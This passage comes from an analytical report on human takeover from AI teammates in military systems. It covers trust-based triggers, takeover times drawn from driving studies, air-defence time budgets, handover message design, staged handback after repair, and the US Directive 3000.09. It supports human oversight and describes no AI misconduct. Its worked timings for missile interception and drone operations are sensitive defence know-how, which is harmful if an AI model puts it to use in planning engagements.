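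Switching to the human whenever the drone was too far from its target produced the highest cost, 55.3, which shows that a performance trigger can be worse than never switching. However, this trigger used the same threshold for switching to the human and back, and a better-designed one might have done well.

The test also favoured Flip-Team by giving it the simulated human's exact probability of override. Each three-second run averaged 1.8 changes of control, which is too fast for any pilot to follow. The condition s / p is a helpful way to think about a takeover, but the test provides almost no evidence of how well people would do under it.

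### A combined rule

A more promising rule is that a fall in trust should prompt a check or a temporary limit on the AI's authority, while takeover requires evidence of failure or high stakes. The pilot can still take control whenever she chooses.

In the example with 1,000 segments, the trust trigger fired 135 times, and each of those alarms would now start a check. Software might compare the aircraft's reported position with a second sensor, or the pilot might ask why it turned. Suppose the check confirms 90% of the real failures and clears 80% of the sound segments. That leaves 36 correct takeovers and 19 needless ones, so the proportion of takeovers that are correct rises from 30% to 65%. But the check also misses four real failures, which brings the total missed to 14. Only triggers that do not depend on trust could catch those.

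A check works only if it brings in new evidence. If the pilot asks a language model whether it is sure and it gives a fluent explanation, she may trust it more without learning anything. Checks also take attention. Mirsky and colleagues note that repeated requests for approval burden people, and that referring a decision to a human achieves little if she lacks the context, time or expertise to make it. Software should therefore do as much of the checking as it can.

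While the check is under way, the aircraft might keep flying but lose permission to enter new areas or take part in an attack. If the alarm is false, this restriction does less harm than a full takeover, and it is easy to reverse. It should apply only to the function in doubt, so a pilot who distrusts the aircraft's target identification should not stop it from dodging missiles.

Distrust alone should sometimes be enough to stop an action, depending on how safe it is to do nothing. *Trusted Autonomy* describes how a supervisor can press an abort button to reject a decision by the Phalanx, a ship's gun that finds, tracks and engages threats by itself. If the gun is tracking what may be a friendly aircraft and nothing threatens the ship, a doubtful supervisor should press the button, because waiting carries little risk. But if a missile is seconds away, aborting could let it sink the ship.

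The rule is weakest in how it treats high stakes, which do not always favour the human. Suppose an AI fails at a task 5% of the time and a pilot fails 3% of the time. If a failure loses 10 points, her expected advantage is only 0.02 × 10 = 0.2 points, below Flip-Team's bar of 2.5. If a failure loses 1,000 points, her advantage is 20 and she should take over. But if she fails 8% of the time, taking over the 1,000-point task makes the expected result 30 points worse. High stakes should therefore prompt a takeover only when the human is likely to do better. Otherwise it would be safer to postpone the task, send the AI to its fallback state, or have the commander approve the plan in advance, when there is time to study it.

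The same applies to evidence of failure. If a camera breaks, the AI should stop identifying targets, but the pilot may not be able to identify them herself or take over in time.

No published experiment appears to have compared this combined rule with a simple trust trigger among military operators. A fair comparison would have to include AI failures that operators do not notice and sound AI decisions that look wrong to them, and it would have to count needless takeovers.

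## Can the human take over in time and perform well?

Even when control switches to a human at the right moment, the takeover can fail because that person may be out of practice, be busy, or act too late. Engineers encountered this problem in factories and cockpits long before uncrewed wingmen existed.

### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge (1983) pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. Those remaining tasks include rare emergencies, which are the hardest part of the job, and the operator no longer does the routine work that used to keep her in practice. Her role may therefore matter more as the system becomes more advanced.

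An experienced plant operator can move a process to a new level with a few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and has to correct repeatedly. An operator who has spent months watching automation may have lost this skill, and may be unable to tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault in the plant or from their own corrections. Operators also usually have to take over after something has gone wrong, when they need more skill and a lighter workload than usual.

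The operator also needs to know what the plant has been doing. Operators who ran plants by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for its behavior. Watching a screen is a poor substitute, because even highly motivated people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Alarms can be used instead, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm fails. Automation can also hide a growing fault by correcting for it until the fault becomes too large to correct.

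Researchers call the resulting loss of performance the out-of-the-loop problem. Bainbridge suggested that operators run the process by hand for a short time in each shift, or practise on a simulator, though a simulator cannot reproduce a fault nobody has thought of. Operators may need the most training for the most reliable systems, because they get the least practice with them.

She also worried that the first people to monitor automation were relying on skills from their years of manual work, which their successors would not have. The same could happen at US Transportation Command, where an AI agent now writes the commander's daily summary. If the agent failed tomorrow, the staff could presumably go back to writing the summary themselves, but in ten years there may be nobody in the office who has ever written one.

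### Noticing, understanding, deciding and acting

If the YFQ-44A's route software fails near a tanker, the F-22 pilot has to notice the warning, understand where the drone is heading, decide where it should go instead, and send the directive. These steps can overlap, and people under pressure sometimes act before they understand the situation.

The time of a person's first action is therefore an incomplete measure of readiness, as Feng (2026) argues in *Human-Aware Agentic Driving*, a review of driving research. In Feng's example, an automated car asks its driver to pause a film and look at roadworks. The driver glances up and replies, "I'm ready." He may have understood the situation, or he may just be doing what the car asked. Another question might show which, but it would take time and attention he needs for driving.

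The time available also changes how people decide. Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Actual Achieved Gain and Optimal Perceived Gain*, had drivers in a simulator respond to a car's suggestions, such as to overtake or to avoid a collision. When drivers had more than 3.5 seconds, their choices were close to the best ones given their own values and the car's accuracy. With less time, they tended to make the simple, cautious choice whatever the car suggested. That may be sensible on a road, where avoiding a collision is rarely wrong, but in air defence it isn't obvious whether firing or holding fire is the cautious choice.

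### An air-defence time budget

The crew of the destroyer USS Carney had "literal seconds" to detect an incoming missile and decide how to engage it, according to Task & Purpose. In a hypothetical engagement, an AI system runs a warship's defences under one operator's supervision. The radar detects a missile 27 km away, flying at 900 metres per second, so it will hit the ship in 30 seconds. After ten seconds, the AI has failed to identify it and prompts the operator to take over. The times for the operator's four steps are assumptions.

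| Step | Time taken | Seconds since detection |
|---|---|---|
| The AI tries to identify the missile | 10 s | 10 |
| The operator notices the request | 3 s | 13 |
| She works out what the object is | 12 s | 25 |
| She decides whether to fire | 5 s | 30 |
| She selects the target and fires | 3 s | 33 |

The missile hits just as she decides. Her deadline is earlier than that, because an interceptor needs time to fly. If the interceptor also averages 900 metres per second and must meet the missile at least 4.5 km from the ship, it has to launch by second 20, when she is still working out what the object is.

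If the AI had asked for help at the moment of detection, she would have fired at second 23, still three seconds late. If the display had also cut the understanding step from 12 seconds to eight, she would have fired with one second to spare. Against a missile flying at a third of the speed, the deadline moves to second 70, and she can fire with 37 seconds to spare even if the AI uses its ten seconds first. Whether a takeover procedure is fast enough therefore depends on the threat.

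### Takeover times in automated driving

The most thorough measurements of human takeover come from civilian research on cars whose software drives until it reaches a limit, then asks the driver to take over. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on such takeovers. It defines takeover time as the time from the request to the driver's first conscious input, usually turning the steering wheel more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10%.

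Drivers took an average of 2.72 seconds to take over from automated driving across the 129 studies combined in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), but the averages of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Drivers took over sooner when the situation was urgent, when the request came as a sound or vibration, and when they had already taken over once in the same experiment. They took longer if they had been holding a device or doing a visual task, such as reading. Age had no consistent effect.

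Complicated road conditions could delay a takeover more than some distractions. In an experiment by Körber and colleagues, which Liang and colleagues include, young drivers took an average of 2.58 seconds to take over in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic. A phone conversation added 0.14 to 0.38 seconds.

Averages are a poor basis for a time budget because some people are much slower. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, note that collisions are outliers in the distribution of takeover times. In another experiment in the review, older drivers who had been reading took 4.33 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.84. If their times followed a lognormal distribution, a common shape with a long tail of slow responses, about one in 12 would have needed more than seven seconds, a common budget in these studies. The situation was not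 urgent, so some of them may have seen no need to hurry.

### Control after the takeover

Drivers take over faster when they have less time, but they tend to drive worse afterwards. In an experiment by Wu and colleagues, drivers took an average of 2.07 seconds to take over when they had three seconds to do so, and 3.08 seconds when they had 15. Wu and colleagues recommended allowing 15 seconds, although a test that rewarded only speed would favour three.

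Liang and colleagues subtracted typical takeover times from the time budgets that various researchers recommend. On average, drivers took 2.65 seconds to respond, less than a third of the budget, and needed another six seconds to deal safely and comfortably with the situation ahead. Liang and colleagues also think a budget can be too long, because a driver may treat a very early request as a false alarm. They draw this as an inverted U, with the best results in the middle, but nobody has yet measured the curve.

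Drivers also have to readjust physically. Kubota (2016), in an article for Stanford University, describes a test-track study in which 22 people repeatedly drove a short course with one lane change. The car drove itself back to the start after each run. After four runs, the researchers made the steering much more sensitive, as if the car had sped up while driving itself. They warned the drivers, who could also test the wheel on a straight stretch first. Even so, the drivers steered quite differently from before. When the researchers restored the normal steering ten runs later, the drivers turned the wheel too little and had to adjust again.

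None of this made anyone miss the lane change. *Motor learning affects Car-To-Driver handover in automated vehicles* (2016) also found that drivers needed no such adjustment after a change in steering torque, the force needed to turn the wheel. But a wobble that is harmless on an empty track could matter for a pilot who takes over an aircraft in close formation, especially if the aircraft has slowed down or become lighter as it burned fuel since she last flew it.

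Trust is a poor guide to whether a person can take over in time and perform well. Feng points out that a driver may be willing to leave a car in control while being unable to resume driving, or may distrust the car and still be able to drive it. Trust probably matters mostly because it affects what people do before a takeover, since someone who trusts the car is more likely to start a film. When falling trust triggers a takeover, the pilot may therefore have been watching closely for several minutes because of her doubts, whereas a pilot who takes over after a sudden failure is more likely to have trusted the aircraft and been doing something else.

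### What carries over to military tasks

The general pattern from driving carries over to military tasks better than the takeover times do. A planner should expect some responses to be much slower than the rest, a longer delay when the scene is crowded, and a period of poor control after the first action. The times carry over less well because a driver already sits at the controls, sees the road directly, and usually has to brake or steer, which she has done for years. An air-defence operator instead sees symbols on a screen, which the enemy may be trying to make misleading.

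Military crews drill for emergencies and expect them, so they may respond faster than a driver watching a film. Planners shouldn't count on this, though. TWZ reports that equipment breakdowns and inexperienced sailors hinder combat information centres on US warships even in peaceful waters.

Driving experiments probably understate how hard it is to take over. Participants know they are in an experiment, so they may be half expecting a takeover. And a session of an hour or so cannot show the loss of skill over months or years that worried Bainbridge.

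For a commander at a headquarters, takeover time is often measured in minutes or hours. If an AI system has managed a supply plan for a week, an officer who takes it over has to find out which convoys have left, what has changed since, and why the AI made the choices it did. Her position is closer to that of the plant operators who came in half an hour early than to that of the driver who grabs the wheel.

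### Many systems, poor links and tired people

Suppose a pilot directs several uncrewed aircraft, and each needs her help for three minutes in every hour, at times unrelated to the others. With four aircraft, when one needs her, there is a 14% chance that at least one other already does. With 12 aircraft, the chance is 43%. Real failures are likely to come in clusters, because one jammer can affect every aircraft in the area. If all 12 need her at once and each takes 20 seconds, the last one waits almost four minutes for help.

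A slow link makes each takeover harder. If video reaches a remote pilot one second late and her commands take another second to return, an aircraft flying at 200 metres per second travels 400 metres before it can respond to what she sees, not counting her reaction time. She also sees the effect of each correction two seconds after making it, so she may overcorrect, much like Bainbridge's inexperienced operators. If the enemy jams the link completely, at a time of its choosing, she can't take over at all.

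Liang and colleagues note that people can tire from long, passive monitoring as well as from hard mental work. Changing operators frequently would help, but each new operator needs time to understand the situation. If that takes 15 minutes and attention fades after 30, changing operators every half hour would leave a fully prepared operator on duty only half the time, unless shifts overlap.

Some tasks are too fast for any operator. Bainbridge argued that when a computer decides faster than a person and considers more factors, the person cannot check each decision as it happens and can only judge whether the results look acceptable overall.

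Several of these pressures have appeared in Ukraine. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief gives a number of facts about the war there:

- One brigade reported losing up to 70% of its drone operators in a single week, which leaves fewer experienced people to take over anything.
- Avengers, an AI platform that searches drone and camera video, can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week. People still validate the targets and decide which weapons to use.
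- The Octopus interceptor drone is designed to destroy incoming Russian drones without a person approving each interception.
- Most systems still have a human in or on the loop. Autonomy often serves to get a drone through jamming or guide it in the last moments of an attack, so there it is the machine that takes over when the human cannot control it.
- Ground robots held frontline positions for 45 days in late 2025, with operators controlling them from safe locations.

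The ground robots suggest that remote human control can work for a slow task. The article's opinions are that exhausted analysts may end up "rubber-stamping" what Avengers finds, and that requiring approval for every interception can cause more deaths than it prevents.

The first of these claims is plausible, but the 12,000 figure doesn't establish it. That is an average of one identification every 50 seconds. A single analyst on duty could do little more than click, while ten analysts would each have about eight minutes per identification. Whether the claim holds depends largely on how many analysts are on duty and how often they correctly reject a target.

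### When takeover is the wrong response

Bainbridge's advice for industrial plants depends on how quickly a failure does harm. If shutting down is simple and cheap, the system should do it automatically. If the process can safely keep running for several minutes, a person can work out what is wrong and deal with it. If a failure does harm within seconds, the response has to be automatic and reliable. If engineers can't provide such a response and the harm from a failure would be unacceptable, they shouldn't build the plant. When the time available is between seconds and several minutes, operators may be able to gain time with a few actions they have practised until they can do them without thinking.

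Taking over from an AI teammate is likewise the wrong response if the human can't finish all four steps in time, can't reach the system, or would do the job worse than the alternatives.

| Situation | Problem with takeover | Safer response |
|---|---|---|
| An AI system finds conflicting data about a building on a target list, and the strike can wait | The officer may have no better data | Pause until someone has checked the building |
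| An uncrewed aircraft loses its link on the way to its task | Nobody can reach it | Enter its fallback state and then fly home |
| A ship's gun has two seconds to stop a missile | The operator is too slow | Limit in advance where, when and at what the gun may fire |

A prior limit lets a commander make the decision while she still has time to think about it. In the air-defence example, she might check that no friendly aircraft in the area could fly faster than 700 metres per second, then authorise the AI to fire at any object heading for the ship above that speed. The AI would not need to identify the missile further, and nobody would have to take over. But a limit protects people only if it is narrow enough. The Patriot's classification criteria were also in place before the battle, and they were broad enough to include a Tornado.

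Stopping can be dangerous too. A robot vehicle that halts when its link fails may be sitting on a road under artillery fire, and an aircraft that circles at a fixed point is easy to find. An enemy who knows how a system responds to a lost link could jam the link to trigger that response. Waiting for human approval can also be dangerous. Suppose 100 attacking drones reach a city over five minutes, and one operator needs five seconds to approve each interception by a defending drone. She can approve 60, and the other 40 get through. Even more might get through if the system paused whenever it was unsure.

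This is a strong argument against using the same fallback state everywhere, though it doesn't show that a takeover would have gone any better. The vehicle could drive to the nearest cover before it stops, and the aircraft could vary its holding point. The interceptors could keep firing, but only at slow, low objects on the expected approach routes. That might be a good rule on a night with no friendly aircraft flying. If helicopters are due back along one of those routes at dawn, the commander needs to change the rule before then, because there may be no time to stop the interceptors once they have launched.

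## How should control pass to the human and back?

When there is time for a takeover, designers must decide whether software switches control automatically or only after the human agrees. They must also decide what to tell the human at that moment and what must happen before control returns to the AI.

### Asking first or switching at once

*Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2025) compared the two ways of switching at the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory. The participants were 24 qualified Army aviators who averaged about 2,600 flight hours. Each did four jobs at once on a desktop simulator: holding a drifting circle on a target, balancing fuel between tanks, responding to warning lights, and retuning radios on instruction. Software could do any of these jobs with a score of 80% to 85%, about as well as a novice or slightly better.

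The software estimated the pilot's workload from the tasks in progress. When this estimate rose above an upper limit, the software picked a job to automate, and when it fell below a lower limit, the software picked one to return to the pilot. In "voluntary" sessions, the software suggested the change by turning a switch red or green, and the pilot decided. In "forced" sessions, the software made the change itself, and the pilot could neither refuse a change nor start one.

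Half the sessions of each kind were "transparent", with an extra panel that showed the workload estimate and the limits. In the "opaque" half, pilots saw only the switches. Each pilot spent ten minutes on each of the four combinations, and the simulator sometimes froze so that they could answer questions about the situation. The table gives average results. In the first four rows, higher scores mean better answers or better performance.

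| Measure | Opaque, forced | Opaque, voluntary | Transparent, forced | Transparent, voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception of the current state (0 to 1) | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Comprehension (0 to 1) | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Projection of what comes next (0 to 1) | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Multitasking efficiency | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Workload rating (0 to 100) | 61.1 | 61.8 | 62.2 | 59.9 |
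| Rating of the automation's performance (1 to 7) | 3.87 | 4.14 | 4.03 | 4.24 |
| Viewing time spent on the fuel task while automated | 18% | 12% | 33% | 14% |

Voluntary handoffs improved comprehension, which averaged 0.84 compared with 0.64 for forced ones. Part of that gain may come from pilots remembering their own decisions, since one comprehension question asked which jobs the software had been doing in the previous round, and pilots are likely to remember a change they have just approved. That memory is still useful, because pilots need to know which jobs are theirs. Perception was slightly worse with voluntary handoffs.

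Vogl and colleagues also conclude that voluntary handoffs raised trust. Their evidence is mostly where pilots looked, since questionnaire ratings hardly changed. Pilots spent about 13% of their viewing time on the automated fuel task in voluntary sessions and 26% in forced ones. Less watching may mean more trust, but in the forced sessions the software could return the fuel task at any moment without the pilot's consent, which gave pilots a reason to watch it however much they trusted the automation.

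Transparency did not significantly raise trust (p = 0.098). The researchers conclude that it increased workload, but the experiment is weak evidence for this until the contradictions between their text and their table of results are resolved. They report that the extra panel reduced multitasking efficiency, the largest effect, but the table shows higher average efficiency with the panel. They also report that the panel worsened projection, but the table shows better projection with it. Pilots' own workload ratings did not differ significantly.

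It also bears only indirectly on takeover after lost trust. The automation's reliability never changed, so no pilot saw it break down. Workload prompted every suggested or forced change, and many of the changes gave jobs to the software. Jobs came back to the pilot because she had attention to spare, whereas a pilot taking over from a failing aircraft may already be overloaded.

Even so, asking first is a reasonable default when there is time for an answer. Vogl and colleagues recommend it, and would keep forced switching for emergencies such as an imminent collision. The display should then show a clear reason for the switch, and there should be a quick way to reverse it. The F-16's ground collision avoidance system forces a switch because it has to work when the pilot is unconscious.

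*Adaptive Autonomy in the Air Force* (Paul, Durrmeyer and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary study with a simulated Rafale fighter, also offers some support for having the AI ask before it takes control. The AI recommended taking over the aircraft's altitude and heading, and participants could accept or reject the recommendation. They missed 8.3% of strikes with the recommendations, 12.5% when they switched on an autopilot themselves, and 33.3% with no help. But the AI never took control without asking, so the study cannot show that asking reduced the misses. The paper also lists the flights with recommendations last in each round, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

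### A graded response

A takeover is only one possible response to doubt. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of research on robots and other machines that act physically, recommends matching the response to the remaining margin for error and the severity of the consequences. When uncertainty is slight, looking again or slowing down may be enough, but a machine that loses a critical sensor may need to enter its fallback state at once. The steps below apply that idea to an AI teammate.

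| Step | What starts it | What the AI may still do |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for evidence | The operator's trust falls, or two readings disagree | Everything |
| Require approval | The next action is hard to undo and the doubt remains | Propose that action, and carry it out once a person approves |
| Narrow its authority | A check finds a fault in one function, or conditions differ from those tested | Everything that does not depend on that function |
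| Pause | The doubt affects the whole task, and waiting is safe | Keep itself safe |
| Human control | There is evidence of failure, and a person can take over in time and do better | Help when the person asks |
| Fallback state | Waiting is unsafe, and nobody can take over in time or do better | Only the safe action planned in advance |

A serious failure can lead straight to the last row of the table. The operator can also take control at any time, without waiting for the conditions in the table to be met.

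Some of these steps are safer than others for software to take without consent. Stopping an aircraft from entering new areas gives the pilot nothing extra to do straight away, but if the software hands her the aircraft to fly, she has a new job that she may not have noticed. It is therefore sensible to let software restrict the AI without asking, but to count a person as being in control only after she accepts. If she doesn't accept in time, the AI enters its fallback state.

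Every step also needs a deadline. A jet flying at 250 metres per second covers five kilometres during a 20-second wait for approval. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends that each monitoring rule specify the assumption it protects, the signal to check and how often, the threshold, the response and its deadline, and who resolves the matter. For the YFQ-44A, the assumption might be that the aircraft's navigation is accurate. Software would compare the aircraft's own estimate of its position with a radar position every second. If the two differed by more than 200 metres for five seconds, then within two seconds the aircraft would lose permission to enter new areas, and the F-22 pilot would decide what to do next.

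The survey treats repeated replanning, rising uncertainty and more frequent interventions as possible signs that the safety margin is shrinking. An aircraft that replans its route six times in ten minutes, for example, may be showing one of these signs even if it has broken no rule. Small signs like these can matter in combination, and they would justify asking for evidence before anything has failed.

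The fallback state has to suit the situation. Draft international rules for autonomous ships require one, along with a human override that works at all times. *Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025) describes a fallback built for a five-metre experimental boat in a Norwegian harbour. While the operator prepares to take over, an AI model interprets images and either chooses a short, cautious manoeuvre from a set of paths over open water or holds the boat in place.

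The researchers asked at least 11 people to judge the possible manoeuvres in each of 40 harbour scenes, some of which contained fires or people in the water. Holding position was acceptable in 45% of scenes, and the best AI model's choice was acceptable in 68%. A fixed rule to stop and wait would therefore have been wrong more than half the time. But the AI was wrong in about a third of the scenes and took 16 seconds to choose, and with only 40 scenes its advantage could be much smaller than it looks. (It was a version of GPT-5, which newer models have overtaken.)

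### What a handover must convey

At a handover, the person taking control needs to know the current state, the reason for the handover, how much time is left, what she can do, and who has control now. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* has a similar list that also includes the task in progress and the system's limitations. The table shows what the F-22 pilot might see if the YFQ-44A's navigation failed.

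| What she needs to know | Example |
|---|---|
| Current state | Heading north, level at 6,000 metres |
| Reason | Navigation and radar positions differ by 600 metres |
| Time left | 40 seconds to the boundary |
| Options | Steer it, circle here, or send it home |
| Who has control | Aircraft is flying until you accept |

Designers can easily leave out the last item because they already know the answer. In a trial of the Norwegian boat, Christensen and colleagues had five people take over from a control room on shore. Three had no experience of driving boats, and none had driven one remotely. They imagined being captains in charge of ten ferries. Each time, the boat encountered a buoy with a flag that warns of divers, and the AI began steering away from it. The participant then took over with a joystick and drove to the nearest dock.

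All five took over safely, but several had not understood whether the AI was steering the boat or only suggesting a manoeuvre. The AI's wording may have contributed. In one run, it included "Proceed mid-channel left of buoy", which could mean that the boat was doing this or that the operator should.

Participants also said the text was too long to use in the moment. The example from that run has about 50 words, which would take more than 12 seconds to read at four words a second. The example in the table has just over 30 words, which may still be too long for an urgent takeover. If an aircraft is seconds from a collision, the display might show only "Climb now, you have control" at first, with the explanation to follow.

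Where the information appears matters too. The display showed a marker on the map and the time since the AI had detected the hazard, but participants who were watching the camera view often missed them. They asked to see the hazard and the boat's path on the camera view. Similarly, a pilot looking outside the cockpit might miss a warning on a map display but hear a spoken one.

The trial helped find such problems, but it cannot show how common they are. The participants came from inside the organisation and had been told beforehand that they would need to take control. The researchers also raised each alert by hand. Nobody tested the suggested improvements, which were shorter text and a clearer label.

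A display may show that a person has control when they never took it. The survey recommends recording who was in control, when that changed, what information supported the change, and whether the recipient took over. Pilots who share a cockpit confirm the change aloud ("You have control", "I have control"). Handovers between a human and an AI teammate need an equivalent, such as a button the human presses to accept control, to avoid leaving no one in control.

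### Giving control back

If software uses the same threshold score to take control from an AI and to return it, control may switch repeatedly. Suppose the score runs from 0 to 1 and nine readings in a row are 0.52, 0.48, 0.51, 0.49, 0.53, 0.47, 0.55, 0.62 and 0.71. With a single threshold of 0.5, control changes hands six times. If the human takes over below 0.5 and the AI gets control back only above 0.7, control changes hands twice.

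Because the threshold for returning control to the AI is higher, the human does the job for seven readings instead of three. The extra work is usually worthwhile if each change of control takes 15 seconds of her attention and risks confusion. Engineers use the same idea in thermostats, which would otherwise switch a heater on and off every few seconds. The performance trigger that did worst in the Flip-Team simulation had only one threshold.

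The values 0.5 and 0.7 are illustrative, and the right gap between them depends on the score's accuracy. Suppose the score estimates the operator's trust, her true trust stays at 0.5, and the errors are normally distributed. If the typical error is 0.16, as it was for OPTIMo with frequent updates, about 11% of estimates will exceed 0.7 by chance. If it is 0.07, about the error of the beta model, only 0.2% will. A score that measures the AI's performance would be a better basis for handback than one that estimates trust, for the same reasons it is often a better basis for takeover.

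Neither kind of score is enough by itself. Trust can recover even when nobody has repaired the machine, as it did in the Dutch house-search experiment, and an AI with an intermittent fault can perform well for an hour. Handback should therefore also require proof that the fault is gone. If a camera broke, a technician has to replace and test it. If smoke caused the errors, the smoke must have cleared. If nobody can find the cause, the AI should keep only the functions that the fault could not have affected.

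A repair can create a new fault, and *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns that evidence about one version of a system may not hold after a significant change. A software update that corrects the route planner might also alter how the aircraft avoids collisions, so technicians should retest both. The survey also treats restoring the conditions a task depends on and authorising the machine to resume the task as separate steps. In a military unit, a technician could confirm the repair, and the operator or commander could then decide whether to return control to the machine.

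That decision should take a deliberate act. On the Norwegian boat, control returns to the autopilot without one. The boat's software combines the two sets of commands as follows:

boat's command = (1 − α) × autopilot + (0.5 + 0.5α) × joystick

When nobody is touching the joystick, α is 0 and the autopilot steers. As the operator moves the joystick, α rises steadily to 1, where the autopilot has no influence. At α = 0.5, the autopilot's command has a weight of 0.5 and the operator's has a weight of 0.75. Once the joystick has been idle for a set time, α falls back to 0 and the autopilot steers again.

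Having the autopilot resume when the operator releases the joystick is convenient for a slow boat in a sheltered harbour, because the operator can make a small correction and let go. It would be dangerous after an autopilot failure, because the operator might let go to study the map and the faulty autopilot would start steering again.

The AI can regain authority in stages, in roughly the reverse order of the graded response. At first, it could propose actions while the human stays in control, so she can compare its choices with her own. It could then act with her approval, and later alone on low-risk tasks. The handback message should cover the same points as the handover message, including any functions the AI is still not allowed to use.

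Someone also has to remember to consider handing control back to the AI. In Lee and Moray's experiment, operators who had taken manual control rarely gave it up, even when they were failing. A reminder every 15 minutes would at least make the operator decide whether she still needed manual control.

### Which rules have evidence behind them

Experiments support only some of these rules, and mostly indirectly.

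| Design rule | Basis | Evidence or reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ask before switching if there is time | Experiment | Comprehension improved among Vogl and colleagues' 24 aviators, but after changes in workload, not failures |
| Choose a fallback state that suits the situation | Experiment | Raters accepted holding position in 45% of harbour scenes |
| Show who has control | Small trial | Several of the five people who took over the boat were unsure |
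| Keep messages short and near where the operator is looking | Small trial | The same five people asked for this, but nobody compared designs |
| Match the response to the danger and the time left | Expert judgement | *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends it |
| Let software restrict the AI unasked, but let only a person accept control | Judgement | A restriction usually gives the operator less to do than a takeover |
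| Set a higher bar for return than for takeover | Judgement and arithmetic | It reduces repeated switching |
| Require proof of repair | Judgement, with indirect support from experiments | Trust can rise when nobody has repaired the machine |
| Return authority in stages | Judgement | Mistakes early in the process do less harm |

Judgement alone can justify some rules, such as having a drone stop relying on a broken sensor. The number of steps in a graded response is harder to settle without an experiment. Some people in the boat trial could not tell two modes apart, and six steps give an operator more modes to confuse. Some units might do better with three: normal operation, restricted operation and human control. An experiment comparing three steps with six, using AI failures that participants did not expect, would help designers decide.

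### From first doubt to handback

Suppose an operator supervises four unarmed drones searching a valley before a supply convoy drives through at 10:00. An AI teammate divides the road among the drones, steers them, and reports each stretch as clear or occupied. The commander uses those reports to decide when the convoy leaves.

At 9:00, drone 3 reports with 92% confidence that the road beside a quarry is clear. A minute earlier, the operator saw dust there on drone 2's video, so her trust in drone 3 falls. She asks for the image drone 3 based its report on and sends drone 2 back to look. Until she has an answer, drone 3's reports need her approval before they reach the commander.

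At 9:02, drone 2 finds two trucks beside the quarry. Drone 3's picture shows an empty road, but the landmarks in it match a place 600 metres further east. Drone 3's camera works, and its vehicle recognition may well be fine, but its position estimate is wrong, so it loses its authority to choose routes and report on the road.

An enemy could be interfering with satellite navigation across the valley, so software also compares the other three drones' pictures with the map. Their positions are correct, so they keep working.

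Drone 3 can't pause because it uses satellite navigation to stay in place. The fault is making it drift at five metres per second towards another unit's airspace, 500 metres away, which it will reach in 100 seconds. Its performance score has fallen from 0.8 to 0.4, below the takeover threshold, and the operator can steer it by video. A message appears beside the video: "Drone 3 drifting east. Position wrong by 600 m. 100 seconds to boundary. Steer or land. AI is flying until you accept."

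If she doesn't accept within 40 seconds, the drone will land where it is, using only its camera and height sensor. She accepts after 15 seconds, and the message changes to "You are flying drone 3". She follows the road back to the launch site, which takes four minutes. She can't check the other drones' reports while flying, so a second soldier checks them.

Drone 3's earlier reports stay on the commander's map after the operator takes control of it. Since 8:40 it has marked three other stretches of road as clear, and it may have been looking at the wrong place each time. At 9:05, the second soldier removes those reports from the map and tells the commander why. The AI then sends drones 1 and 2 to search those stretches again. Otherwise, the commander could send the convoy along a road that nobody has searched.

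By 9:20, drone 3's score has risen to 0.72 because it has been sitting at the launch site and reporting its position correctly. It stays on the ground because nobody has found the cause, though the AI could send it up again if only the score mattered.

At 9:35, a technician finds a loose antenna cable and replaces it. He then flies the drone by hand over 30 known positions, with sharp turns between them in case the new connection fails only under strain. The drone gets all 30 positions right, so a remaining error rate of 10% or more is unlikely.

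At 9:55, the technician confirms the repair. The drone's score is 0.85, and the operator presses a button to let the AI choose its routes again. She continues to approve its road reports for 20 minutes and compares them with drone 2's pictures. The reports match the pictures, so at 10:15 she lifts the last restriction. By then the convoy has left, ten minutes late, after the other three drones finished searching the road.

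## What do military rules and tests require of human takeover?

The drone operator in the valley could take control of drone 3 because its designers had given her a way to steer it and a message explaining why she should. Military rules generally require a way to stop a system but give much less guidance on when a person should use it. None of the official requirements described below directs an operator to take over because she has stopped trusting the machine.

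### The US directive and its overdue revision

The main US text is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09. It requires designers to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve every target. A weapon that selects and engages targets by itself usually needs approval from three senior officials before development and again before fielding. Some human-supervised defences, such as a gun that protects a crewed ship from missiles, are exempt from that review.

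Four of its requirements bear on takeover:

- The display must show the system's status and make clear which actions belong to the operator. It must also give her clear procedures for switching functions on and off.
- The services must certify that operators have trained on the system, and review that training so that operators and commanders understand its limits, including under enemy interference.
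- A supervised weapon must let its operator stop an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur".
- If a weapon cannot complete an engagement within the time, area and other limits its commander intended, it must end the engagement or get further input from the operator before continuing.

The last of these is the closest thing to a takeover trigger, but it depends on limits that software can check, not on the operator's opinion of the weapon. It also requires only her input, so she need not take control. The directive does not mention trust, though its definition of a failure comes a little closer to the idea because it includes a "perceived" loss of function as well as an actual one. A pilot who wrongly thinks her aircraft is malfunctioning has met that definition, but meeting it does not trigger a takeover.

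The directive excludes unarmed vehicles and any system that is not a weapon. It therefore barely applies to a chatbot that misreads a ship's cargo, or to software that combines intelligence for a target list. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues for updating the definitions to treat the kill chain (the sequence from finding a target to striking it) as a weapon system in its own right.

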